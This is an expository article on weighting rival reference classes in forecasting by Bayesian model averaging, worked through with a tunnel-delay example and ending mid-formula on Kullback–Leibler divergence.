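# Weighting rival reference classes by past predictive fit: Bayesian model averaging, pseudo-BMA and stacking

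## Reference classes and the problem of choosing between them

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case in hand. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and the simplest forecast uses it as the probability for the new case. An insurer can estimate the chance that a 50-year-old customer will die within a year from the share of earlier 50-year-old customers who did. A city planning a tunnel can look up how often earlier tunnels ran over budget. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for this approach because people who plan from the details of their own project tend to underestimate its cost and duration, and using the record of similar projects corrects for that.

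A case belongs to many classes at once. The customer of fifty may also smoke, run marathons and come from a long-lived family, and each of those facts places the customer in a different set of past customers with a different death rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between these classes the reference class problem. Statisticians face a similar problem when several models give different predictions from the same data. Some of their methods, including Bayesian model averaging, pseudo-BMA and stacking, score the models on cases with known outcomes and turn the scores into weights. A forecaster can apply these methods to reference classes by writing each class as a model.

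### Venn's consumptive Englishman

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an imaginary man called John Smith. In one version, Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, so three survival rates apply to him. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer.

Conflicts of this kind are mild when one class sits inside another, as Englishmen sit inside men and men inside mammals. The narrower class resembles Smith more closely but holds fewer cases, so Venn advised narrowing until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in likeness. Conflicts are worse when the classes merely overlap. Venn asked readers to suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). If John Smith is a consumptive Englishman,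 the two classes give a doctor opposite answers about whether to send him there.

The figures for Englishmen and for consumptives can both be true. If consumptive Englishmen are a small part of each class, they may nearly all die in Madeira or nearly all recover, and either result fits both figures. Venn thought a doctor would in practice use the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs has more to do with his health than his birthplace does, but he admitted that this choice relies on medical knowledge that neither figure contains. He also noticed that an insurance office could set Smith's premium from either table and break even in the long run, provided the mix of customers stayed the same. So a base rate can be accurate for its class and still be the wrong one to use for Smith.

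Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, gave the problem its name. He argued that finding the probability of a single future event requires placing it in a class, and that the event has many probabilities because it fits into many classes. His 1949 rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This rule handles nested classes but doesn't resolve the Madeira example. When two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap, Reichenbach thought the only option was to collect some, as Thorn explains in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*.

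### Picking, averaging and weighting

A forecaster who cannot collect that data can still pick one class and ignore the others. The result is easy to explain, but Smith's chance of harm is then either 90 percent or 10 percent, depending on a choice that nobody can defend from the figures.

Averaging the classes by judgement makes the choice between them less stark. The doctor gives lungs perhaps four times as much weight as birthplace and arrives at 26 percent. Sensible people often do this, but a colleague with the same two classes may arrive at 50 percent, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

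Thorn replaces the judgement with a formula. Take all pairs made of one member from each class, and keep only the pairs in which both members have the outcome or both lack it. Smith paired with himself belongs to that set, and the set is more specific than either class alone. If the outcome has frequency r₁ in one class and r₂ in the other, its frequency among the pairs is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

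In Thorn's example, 60 percent of the people in a building's south-facing flats own a car, and 40 percent of those on the third floor do. For Robert, who lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor, the formula gives 50 percent, as it does for Smith in Madeira. When both classes have a rate of 80 percent, the formula gives 94 percent, on the reasoning that two separate signs of the same thing are stronger evidence than one.

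This formula is ingenious but hard to recommend for rare events. It matches Bayes' rule if the prior odds are even and membership in one class is independent of membership in the other given the outcome. Two classes that each have a 1 percent rate therefore combine to about 1 in 10,000, even when 1 percent is also the rate in the whole population, so that neither membership carries any information. The formula also treats the lung and birthplace classes alike, however badly one has predicted in the past.

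The remaining option is to give more weight to the classes that would have predicted past cases better. A doctor with notes on earlier patients can work out what probability each class would have given for each patient and compare it with what happened. People can still argue about which patients to count, but once they agree, anyone can repeat the calculation.

### Forecasts, scores and mixtures

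A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a person or a rule assigns to an event before anyone knows the outcome. The forecaster turns a reference class into a class model by writing it as a rule that gives a probability forecast for every case in the notes. These cases form the scored record, which is the same for every class. In the Madeira example, the nationality model gives a consumptive Englishman a 0.9 chance of harm, and the lung model gives him a 0.1 chance.

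The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose Smith goes to Madeira and gets better. The nationality model gave that outcome a probability of 0.1, so it scores ln 0.1, or about −2.30. The lung model gave it 0.9 and scores about −0.11. Higher is better, zero is the maximum, and a forecast of 50 percent scores about −0.69 whatever happens. Scores from separate cases add up, so each class has one total for its whole record.

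The log score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of −0.61 by reporting 70 percent and −0.76 by reporting 90 percent. If a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, its total score is minus infinity, however well it predicts afterward.

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose one of the two models is right and each has a prior of one half. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability the model assigned to the outcome, then rescales the products to sum to one. Smith's recovery gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the nationality model and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the lung model, so the posteriors are 0.1 and 0.9. If the next consumptive Englishman gets worse, both posteriors return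 to one half. Over a whole record, a model's posterior depends on its prior and its marginal likelihood, which is the probability it assigned to all the outcomes together.

A mixture is a weighted average of the models' probabilities, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. After Smith's recovery the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so the next patient's chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Unlike the result of Thorn's formula, a mixture never falls outside the range of the models' probabilities, but it can still predict better than any of the models. For example, if one consumptive Englishman gets worse and another recovers, each model gave 0.9 to one result and 0.1 to the other, for a total log score of −2.41. An equal mixture gave 0.5 to both results and scores −1.39.

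### Classes as statistical models

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, gives one of the clearest arguments for treating reference classes as models. In his example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to prove the cause by showing that exposure doubled her risk. To show this, she needs a baseline risk, which depends on the reference class. Her lawyers will propose the background rate among women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defence will reply that she smokes or takes hormone supplements, which would put her in a class with a higher background rate. A jury's common sense would reject a class of women who own blue handbags and like sushi, so no lawyer will propose one. Common sense is much less useful for choosing between two plausible classes.

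Cheng argues that choosing a reference class and choosing a statistical model are the same problem. If students' grades are plotted against their hours of study, a sufficiently wiggly curve can follow the points very closely. But that curve fits the noise as well as the pattern, so it will predict new students' grades worse than a plainer curve. Statisticians call this overfitting. A very narrow reference class overfits in the same way, because its base rate depends on chance variation in a few cases. A very broad class underfits, because it ignores differences that matter.

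Statisticians have several criteria for striking the balance. A common one, the Akaike Information Criterion, amounts to taking a model's log score on the data used to fit it and subtracting one point for each number fitted. Suppose that 10 of 40 past cases had the outcome. A single class with a base rate of 25 percent scores −22.5 before the penalty. Splitting it into two classes of twenty, with six outcomes in one and four in the other, raises the score to −22.2. That gain of 0.3 is less than the one-point penalty for the second base rate, so the criterion selects the broad class. If nine of the outcomes had been in one class and one in the other, the score would have risen to −17.7, a gain well above the penalty, and the criterion would have selected the split.

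Cheng limits the claim to the courtroom. Nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but a court does not need to. Each side proposes a reference class, and the judge or jury only has to decide which of the two is better.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician Franklin (2010) replied that a simpler part of statistics, feature selection, solves most of the problem. Feature selection means finding which recorded properties of a case are correlated with the outcome and dropping those that duplicate information in the others. The right class is then everyone who shares all the relevant features. Franklin's example is Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers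 caught at that airport in the same period. Shonubi's day job was collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge, but other toll collectors did not belong in the average because there was no reason to think that toll collecting was related to quantities of heroin.

The method works as long as the ideal class has enough members. If eighteen of the twenty cars on a surveillance video ran a red light, the base rate is 90 percent, but with so few cars a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. Sometimes there are no data on the ideal class. Franklin discusses an old puzzle about whether a Texan philosopher is a millionaire, given that 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires and nobody has counted the Texan philosophers. Franklin calls this problem "unsolved". Any combination of the two figures is unreliable, and the parties may have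 to argue over whether Texas or philosophy has more to do with wealth. Feature selection is simpler than model selection, but it does not solve Venn's hard case.

Franklin's other objection seems more useful to forecasters. Franklin calls the Akaike criterion, which Cheng recommends, a respectable option but doubts that having few parameters is what makes a model predict well. Franklin writes, "Prediction is what counts, and simplicity may or may not help it". Some smoothing methods, which replace each data point with an average of its neighbours, predict just as well with a great many parameters. Statisticians usually decide how much to smooth by cross-validation, in which they leave a point out, predict it from the rest and see how close they came.

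If so, a forecaster should judge a class by how well it predicts cases that were not used to build it. Unlike a judge, a forecaster has to give a number and does not have to choose a single class. When each of two classes has done well on cases where the other did badly, dropping either one loses information.

### Thousands of forecasts, or one

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that how much past cases can settle depends on how many forecasts there are to make. They distinguish a single forecast about one person from the forecasts a hospital or insurer makes for thousands of people using a model, and argue that the reference class problem is less serious in the second case.

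Their method comes from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022). Suppose a hospital has two models of the chance that a patient will be readmitted, and their forecasts differ by more than five percentage points for at least 5 percent of patients. Those patients can be split into two groups by which model gives the higher forecast, and at least one group must contain 2.5 percent or more of all patients. The models' average forecasts for that group are more than five points apart, so at least one average must miss the group's true readmission rate by more than two and a half points. Enough data will show which model is wrong.

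The same data can be used to correct the models. Suppose their forecasts average 30 and 20 percent over the group, and 28 percent of the patients come back. The second model is eight points too low there, so adding eight points to each of its forecasts for the group reduces its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and an outcome coded as 1 or 0, for which lower is better. The hospital then looks for the next group on which the models differ. Each correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least a certain amount, and the score cannot go below zero, so the process has to end. It ends only when the models nearly agree. Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that bringing two fairly good models within five points of each other on 95 percent of cases takes about 800 rounds and up to 34,000 cases, a modest amount of data for a hospital system. The corrected models may still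 share an error on some group that nobody has examined, but both are at least as accurate as the originals.

A single case offers no such test. Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a rodeo at which only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Ten of the spectators are boy scouts, and nine of those paid; three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if one goes by the crowd, 10 percent by the scouts and 33 percent by the Canadians, and there is no larger group of Canadian scouts on which to check. (As it happens, the figures give Alfred away. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody must be both, and that can only be Alfred. He paid. Real overlaps are seldom so obliging.)

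Many of the forecasts people most want concern a single case, like Alfred's. Examples are whether a particular war will break out and when artificial general intelligence will arrive. For the latter, forecasters have proposed several reference classes with very different base rates. The outcome will come too late to help choose a class, but a forecaster can collect earlier questions whose answers are known, write each class as a model that gives a probability for all of them, score the models on those questions, and use the resulting weights for the new question. This assumes that models that predicted the old cases well will also predict the new one well, which no score on the old cases can establish. The forecaster also still needs the kind of judgement Venn's doctor made about lungs and birthplaces, partly to decide which old cases belong in the record.

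Such records are also usually short. Someone studying wars or inventions may have thirty cases where a hospital has thirty thousand. If the true rate is around 25 percent, chance will typically move the frequency in thirty cases by about eight percentage points in either direction, so classes that predict 20 percent and 30 percent will often both look acceptable. The forecaster then has no grounds for rejecting either and has to decide how much weight to give each.

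## Scoring each class on a shared record and computing Bayesian weights

Suppose a city wants to estimate the chance that its new metro tunnel will open at least two years late. One planner uses the base rate for large transport projects, 10 percent in this invented example, and another uses the rate for metro tunnels, 40 percent. The planners can compare the two classes' track records only after using both classes to forecast the same past projects.

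### From a class to a class model

A base rate covers only the members of its class, but the record usually contains other cases too. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) splits every probability forecast into an abstraction, which is the handful of facts the forecaster keeps about a case, and a predictor, which turns those facts into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, they presumably kept the fact that she carried a particular gene mutation and looked up how often women with that mutation develop the disease. That frequency is one row of a table, and women without the mutation belong in other rows. A class model is the whole table, with a row for every kind of case in the record.

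So the planner who favours metro tunnels also needs a figure for road tunnels and water tunnels, if the record contains any. Choosing the rows does not determine the figures in them. Höltgen points out that two mortality tables can give different death rates for the same group of people.

The simplest figure is a fixed rate. If 3 of 60 earlier road tunnels opened two years late, the model gives every road tunnel in the record a 5 percent chance of the same delay, however many turn out late. Fixed rates are risky for small classes. If none of five earlier cable cars opened late, the rate is zero, and the first late cable car in the record gives the model a log score of minus infinity.

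The alternative is to treat the rate as unknown and spread probability over its possible values. Statisticians usually do this with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives a rate p a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. When a and b are both 1, the distribution is uniform, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After s events in n cases, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The result is another beta distribution, with parameters a + s and b + n − s, and its mean is the probability of an event in the next case:

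(a + s) / (a + b + n).

A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the count, so 3 events in 60 cases give 4/62, or 6.5 percent. This raises the road-tunnel forecast by only 1.5 percentage points, but it raises the cable-car forecast from zero to 1/7, or 14 percent.

A forecaster who treats the rate as unknown can also update it after each case in the record. The road-tunnel forecast starts at 4/62, and if the first road tunnel in the record opened late, the forecast for the next one rises to 5/63, or about 8 percent. For a class with thousands of members, the choice between a fixed and an unknown rate hardly matters.

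### Why every class must forecast the same cases

Base rates should be scored on the same cases, because total log scores on each class's own members aren't comparable. Suppose 3 of 60 road tunnels were late and 4 of 10 metro tunnels were. A rate of 5 percent has a total log score of −11.9 on the road tunnels, and a rate of 40 percent has a total of −6.7 on the metro tunnels. The difference corresponds to a likelihood ratio of nearly 180 to 1 in favour of the metro class, but the road total includes fifty more scores, and log scores are never positive.

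Dividing by the number of cases reverses the ranking, giving −0.20 per road tunnel and −0.67 per metro tunnel. This is no better, because rare events are easier to forecast than events that happen 40 percent of the time. By that measure, the best reference class for a metro tunnel would be one whose members are never late, even if they had nothing to do with tunnels.

When all the classes forecast the same cases, no class can gain an advantage from having more cases or easier ones. Roth and Tolbert's method for correcting two hospital models also relies on shared cases, using patients for whom both models have made a forecast.

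The record also has to be separate from the cases that supplied the base rates. If five of the 60 road tunnels are in the record, the forecaster should recompute the rate from the other 55. A class model should use only facts that people knew before each case was resolved.

### Choosing the record

The choice of record can matter as much as the choice of classes. The forecaster might use the target's own history, resolved cases that resemble the target, or proxy outcomes.

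The target's own history is the closest match. A city that has already built four metro tunnels can score the classes on those four, which had the same soil and some of the same contractors. But four cases are too few to estimate a rate well, and a lucky run will favour the wrong class. *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (2021) describes a similar problem in business and economic forecasting, where analysts usually select or weight models for each data series using that series alone. It proposes checking a large collection of other series to see how often the selection criterion favours a model that later forecasts badly.

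For example, suppose that model A forecast best in 600 of 1,000 reference series and model B in the other 400, and that the criterion picked A in 70 percent of the series where A was best and in 45 percent of the series where B was best. When the criterion picks A for a new series, the probability that A is the better model is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 70 percent. When it picks B, the probability that B is better is only 55 percent. An analyst who looked only at the new series would put far too much trust in the choice of B.

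Resolved analogous cases are more plentiful but resemble the target less. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) notes that Kahneman and Tversky told forecasters to use similar cases but gave no further instructions for building a class. The study forms a separate reference class for each company, uses the whole spread of sales growth within it as the forecast, and tests the forecasts out of sample on data from 1950 to 2019. Because the rule for forming a class applies to any company, forecasters can test several rules on one shared record, though few people who forecast tunnels or wars have seventy years of comparable data.

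A proxy outcome is something that happens more often, or sooner, than the event of interest and seems to have similar causes. The city could score the classes on whether past tunnels missed their first construction milestone. This gives a longer record, because it includes tunnels still under construction. But each class then needs a base rate for missed milestones, and the weights will depend on how well the classes predict those. If early delays mostly come from paperwork and two-year delays mostly come from geology, a class that predicts missed milestones well may not be much good at predicting two-year delays.

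Höltgen gives a reason to prefer cases like the target. Forecasts are calibrated on a set of cases if their probabilities add up to the number of events that happened. Past calibration is good evidence of future calibration when both sets of cases come from the same population and the sampling is unbiased. In one of Höltgen's calculations, fewer than 10 percent of possible samples of 200 cases would mislead a forecaster about future calibration, and only 0.4 percent of samples of 500 would. The calculation does not apply to cases from a different population.

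Höltgen also argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose whichever method they expect to be well calibrated on the cases they care about. But the planners of a single tunnel must decide which past cases count as similar before they can tell which method that is, so the record is itself a reference class.

For most one-off questions, analogous cases are probably the best default, including the target's own history if it exists. Proxies make sense when the event itself is too rare to score. Computing the weights on a second plausible record is also worthwhile. If the ranking of the classes changes, the forecast depends on which record is the better guide, and the formula for the weights can't be used to determine that.

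### From the record to the weights

Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, derives Bayesian model averaging from the ordinary rules of probability. Write M₁ to M_K for the class models and y for the outcomes in the record. If exactly one of the models is right, the probability of the event in the new case is the average of what the models give, weighted by how probable each model is after the record:

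P(event | y) = Σₖ P(event | Mₖ, y) × P(Mₖ | y).

Bayes' rule supplies the weights, as it did for the two models in the Madeira example:

P(Mₖ | y) = P(y | Mₖ) P(Mₖ) / Σⱼ P(y | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ).

Here P(Mₖ) is the prior probability of the model, and P(y | Mₖ) is its marginal likelihood. For a class with a fixed rate q, the marginal likelihood of s events in n independent cases is qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˢ. For a class with an unknown rate, it is the average of that expression over the prior for the rate:

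P(y | Mₖ) = ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ πₖ(p) dp,

where πₖ is the prior density within class k.

Suppose the city's record has 20 tunnels, of which 4 opened at least two years late. Class A, large transport projects, gives each tunnel a 10 percent chance of being that late, while Class B, metro tunnels, gives each a 40 percent chance. The planners have no reason to prefer either class in advance, so each class has a prior probability of one half.

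| | Class A (10%) | Class B (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.1⁴ × 0.9¹⁶ = 18.5 in a million | 0.4⁴ × 0.6¹⁶ = 7.2 in a million |
| Multiplied by the prior of 0.5 | 9.3 in a million | 3.6 in a million |
| Weight | 72% | 28% |
| Weight × rate | 7.2 points | 11.2 points |

The two contributions add up to a forecast of 18.4 percent. Both marginal likelihoods are tiny because any particular sequence of 20 outcomes is improbable. The chance of four late tunnels in any order is 4,845 times as large under either class, so using it instead would leave the weights unchanged.

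The same calculation is quicker with odds. Every tunnel that opened on time multiplies the odds in favour of class A by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Every late one divides them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Sixteen on-time tunnels and four late ones give 1.5¹⁶ / 4⁴ = 657/256, or about 2.6 to 1. Statisticians call this ratio of marginal likelihoods the Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, describe any value between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention".

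A single tunnel can change the forecast a great deal. If five of the 20 had been late, class A's weight would have fallen to 30 percent and the forecast would have been 31 percent. If three had been late, class A's weight would have been 94 percent and the forecast 12 percent. The forecast also depends on the priors on the classes. A planner who initially thought class B four times as likely as class A would get a forecast of 28 percent.

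The example is also unfair to class B because it applies the 40 percent metro rate to all 20 tunnels, even those that don't carry metros. Suppose ten carry metros, ten carry water, and all four late ones carry metros. If earlier water tunnels were late 5 percent of the time, a sensible version of class B gives each metro tunnel a 40 percent chance of being late and each water tunnel a 5 percent chance. Its marginal likelihood is then 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ × 0.95¹⁰, or 715 in a million. Class B's weight rises from 28 to 97 percent, and the forecast rises to 39 percent.

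Only class B's figures for cases outside the class have changed; the record and both classes' figures for the new tunnel are the same. If a class gives every case the same probability, the record can be used to test only whether that probability is close to the overall frequency. Testing whether the class distinguishes risky cases from safe ones requires different figures for different kinds of case.

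### The marginal likelihood as a series of forecasts

The probability of a whole record is the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = P(y₁ | M) × P(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M).

Each factor is a one-step-ahead forecast that uses only the earlier outcomes in the record, so the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is the model's total log score from forecasting the record one case at a time. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces this use of the factorisation to work Philip Dawid published in 1984. For a fixed rate, the forecast never changes, so the total is the sum of 20 separate log scores. It is −10.9 for class A and −11.8 for class B, and the exponential of the difference is the Bayes factor of 2.6.

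When the on-time rate is unknown, the forecast changes after every case. With a uniform prior, the first forecast is a 50 percent chance of finishing on time. Suppose the first three tunnels are on time, on time and late. The model gave those outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, with a product of 1/12. If the late tunnel had come first, the probabilities would have been 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and the product would still be 1/12, so the total log score does not depend on the order of the cases. Fong and Holmes (2019) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log score is essentially the only scoring rule with this property. Under any other rule, two planners with the same model and the same 20 cases could get different totals by ordering the cases differently.

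Kass and Raftery value this reading of the marginal likelihood because it does not require believing that one of the models is true. The log of the Bayes factor is the amount by which one model's forecasts outscored the other's. This test is fairer than fitting a curve to known points because each model predicts each outcome "exactly once", as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* puts it, and does so without using later outcomes.

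The planners could also ignore both classes and forecast 20 percent, because 4 of 20 similar tunnels were late. They can add this option as class C, which has an unknown rate and a uniform prior on that rate. Once the record is included, class C's forecast is 5/22, or 22.7 percent. Its marginal likelihood is 4! × 16! / 21!, or 9.8 in a million. With equal priors on the three classes, A gets 52 percent of the weight, B gets 20 percent and C gets 28 percent, and the combined forecast is 19.6 percent.

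Class C's marginal likelihood is only about half of class A's, although its final forecast is much closer to the observed frequency. This is because class C started at 50 percent and needed several cases to come down, while class A started at 10 percent and stayed there. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in any log marginal likelihood come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5 percent of the data. In a record of 20 tunnels, these are the first two forecasts, which use at most one earlier tunnel and depend almost entirely on the prior for the rate.

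### Priors inside a class

Suppose a planner thinks it absurd that more than half of all tunnels could open two years late, and so replaces class C's uniform prior on 0 to 1 with a uniform prior on 0 to 0.5. The density doubles over the remaining range, which contains nearly all the rates that fit the record, so the marginal likelihood rises from 9.8 to 19.6 in a million. But the forecast falls only from 22.7 to 22.6 percent, because the record already made rates above one half very improbable.

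With equal priors, class C's weight rises from 28 to 43 percent and overtakes class A's. The combined forecast rises only from 19.6 to 20.2 percent, because the three classes' forecasts happen to fall on both sides of it. If class C's forecast had been 60 percent, the same change in weights would have moved the combined forecast much further.

A rate has to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much harm a wide prior can do, but other quantities have no such limits. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a scale of 10 is almost flat over that range, and so is one with a scale of 100 or 1,000. Each tenfold increase leaves the estimate almost the same but divides the model's posterior probability by about ten. A forecaster could have this problem when modelling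 the waiting time until an event in a class, since a waiting time has no upper limit. In what statisticians call Bartlett's paradox, a wide enough prior, even one intended to be neutral, guarantees that the model loses to any rival that fixes the parameter's value.

More data will not remove the problem. As cases accumulate, the prior has less and less effect on the estimated rate within one class. But the Bayes factor between two classes still depends on the priors, as Steel stresses, because the early forecasts remain in the product. If the planners had 2,000 tunnels instead of 20 and 400 were late, halving the range of class C's prior would still double its marginal likelihood.

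Bayes' rule is still working correctly here. A planner who excluded rates above one half before seeing the record took a risk, and deserves some credit if the record turns out to be consistent with that choice. But a uniform prior picked out of habit is a problem, because it affects the weights just as a considered prediction would.

Fong and Holmes suggest using the first part of the data only for training and scoring the rest. They average over the possible choices of training cases so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the cases. They tested this on 100 simulated points scattered around a straight line. With a moderate prior on the slope, the marginal likelihood favoured a line over a constant by 2.6 log points. With a very vague prior, it wrongly favoured the constant by 2.0. When a tenth of the points were used only for training, the score favoured the line by 2.9 even with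 the vague prior. In the tunnel example, using ten of the 20 cases only for training reduces the advantage of class C's narrower prior from a factor of 2 to about 1.06. Leave-one-out scores extend this idea by predicting each case from all the others.

Another remedy is to base each prior on the reference class's own members. Kass and Raftery discuss a study of mutations in one strain of *E. coli* in which data on twelve other strains could supply the prior. They remark that such closely related data are rare, but every reference class has past members. The road-tunnel class had 3 late openings in 60, so its prior can be a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 58. On the city's 20 tunnels, the class's marginal likelihood is then 8.1 in a million and its final forecast is 8/82, or 9.8 percent. Had the planners fixed the rate at 4/62, the marginal likelihood would have been 6.0 in a million,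 and the forecast would have stayed at 6.5 percent.

When no such data exist, Kass and Raftery recommend recomputing the Bayes factor under several priors, for instance after halving and doubling the prior's spread. If the combined forecast changes by only a few points, the planners don't need to decide which prior is best.

### When Bayesian weights are the best possible

Yao and colleagues describe Bayesian model averaging as optimal "if the prior is correct". In the tunnel example, the prior would be correct if a fair coin toss chose between class A and class B, and the chosen class's rate then generated 20 tunnels and one more. Over many repetitions, class A will have produced 72 percent of the runs in which exactly 4 of the first 20 tunnels were late, and the extra tunnel will be late in 18.4 percent of those runs. A forecast of 18.4 percent has the best expected log score across those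 runs, better than choosing the more probable class and forecasting 10 percent. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a general result that averaging has lower risk under the log score than using any single model.

The advantage can be small in practice. *Bayesian model averaging* (Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, 1999) reports better predictions from averaging in several real data sets. In a published comment, the statistician David Draper re-examined one of these, a study of patients with liver disease. The patients that averaging identified as high-risk had a death rate of 81 percent, compared with 75 and 72 percent for the groups identified by two methods of choosing a single model. But each figure had a standard error of five or six percentage points, and Draper called the result "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". Draper suspected that averaging helps most when there are few observations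 for each variable considered. This is encouraging for people who compare reference classes on short records, although one example is weak evidence.

The coin-toss story assumes that one of the classes is the process that generated the cases, a situation statisticians call M-closed. It also assumes that the priors on the classes, and on any unknown rates inside them, match how often each possibility arises. The new tunnel must come from the same process as the record, and the cases must be independent once the rate is known.

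The outcomes in a record are often not independent. If one contractor dug half the tunnels and went bankrupt, several late openings may have a single cause, and the record contains less information than its length suggests. In the extreme case, if every tunnel appears in the record twice under different names, class A's weight rises from 72 to 87 percent even though the duplicates add no information.

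A forecaster can allow for this by letting the rate vary between groups of cases. Kass and Raftery describe such a model for the basketball player Larry Bird, whose shooting percentage ranged from 21 to 92 percent over 44 games. One model gave Bird the same chance of scoring on every shot, and the other drew a new chance for each game from a beta distribution. A conventional test could not reject the constant rate, but 44 games might have been too few to detect a difference. The Bayes factor between the two models measures how strongly the games support one over the other. The planners could use a Bayes factor to compare a constant rate for all tunnels with one that varies by contractor.

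The most doubtful assumption is that one of the classes is right. Class A's forecasts for the 20 tunnels add up to 2 late openings and class B's add up to 8, but 4 tunnels were late. Chance could explain either gap. If the true rate were 10 percent, four or more tunnels would be late about 13 percent of the time. If it were 40 percent, four or fewer would be late about 5 percent of the time. But a rate near 20 percent fits better than either, and neither class has to be correct. If the true rate is 20 percent, class A will still get nearly all the weight as the record grows.

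## What Bayesian weights do when no reference class is right

Suppose the planners add records from other cities until they have 100 tunnels on file, of which 20, still 20 percent, opened at least two years late. They keep equal priors and the same two classes, with late rates of 10 percent for A and 40 percent for B. The odds in favour of class A become 1.5⁸⁰ / 4²⁰, or about 111 to 1. Class A's weight is then 99.1 percent, and the forecast probability that the new tunnel opens at least two years late is 10.3 percent.

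| Tunnels in the record | Late | Weight on class A | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 72.0% | 18.4% |
| 40 | 8 | 86.8% | 14.0% |
| 60 | 12 | 94.4% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.1% | 10.3% |
| 200 | 40 | 99.99% | 10.0% |

More data has made the forecast worse. If the true rate is 20 percent, a forecast of 18.4 percent has an expected log score of −0.501 per tunnel, and a forecast of 10.3 percent has an expected score of −0.542. Planners who ignored the record and gave the classes equal weight would forecast 25 percent, with an expected score of −0.507. The good forecast at 20 tunnels was partly luck, because the weights were then close to two to one, which gives 20 percent, before they became much more lopsided.

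The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the true rate is either 10 percent or 40 percent.

### Closed, complete and open problems

Statisticians classify such problems by how the true model relates to the candidates. The published version of *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) takes three definitions from a textbook by Bernardo and Smith. The M in their names stands for the list of models.

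A problem is M-closed if one of the candidates is the true model, although nobody knows which. It is M-complete if the true model exists but is not on the list, and people use the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. For example, engineers might have a trusted simulation of tunnelling that takes a month to run, but use simpler models because the council wants an answer by Friday. A problem is M-open if the true model is not on the list and nobody can specify it, because they lack the time, expertise or computing power.

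Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, draw the line between M-complete and M-open differently. They call a problem M-complete when a true model plausibly exists, even if nobody could write it down, and M-open when it makes no sense to imagine one. Their example of an M-open problem is the collected works of Shakespeare, treated as a sequence of letters. A program might guess the next letter better than chance, but nobody expects it to write another *Hamlet*. Tunnel delays are M-open by the earlier definition and arguably M-complete by this one, but Bayesian weights behave the same way under either label.

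Reference classes are nearly always M-open in the first sense. A class model is true only if every figure in its table is exactly right and the cases in each row are independent. Planners choose a class because somebody has kept records on it, and few think it captures the causes of delay. Metro tunnels differ in soil, length, contractor and politics, so a rate of 40 percent is an average over many different chances. It could still be the right figure for a new tunnel if the tunnel came from the same mix and the planners knew nothing else about it. But the mix changes from one city and decade to the next, the base rate comes from a limited number of past cases, and the planners usually know something else about the tunnel.

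Some reference classes may be right for practical purposes, such as one based on the one in four chance that a child of two carriers of a recessive disease will inherit it. But a planner who could specify the process that delays tunnels would have little need for reference classes.

### Why one class ends up with all the weight

The usual measure of how far a model is from the truth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average log score that a forecaster loses per case by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. If the true rate is p and a class gives every case a probability q, the divergence is

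D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

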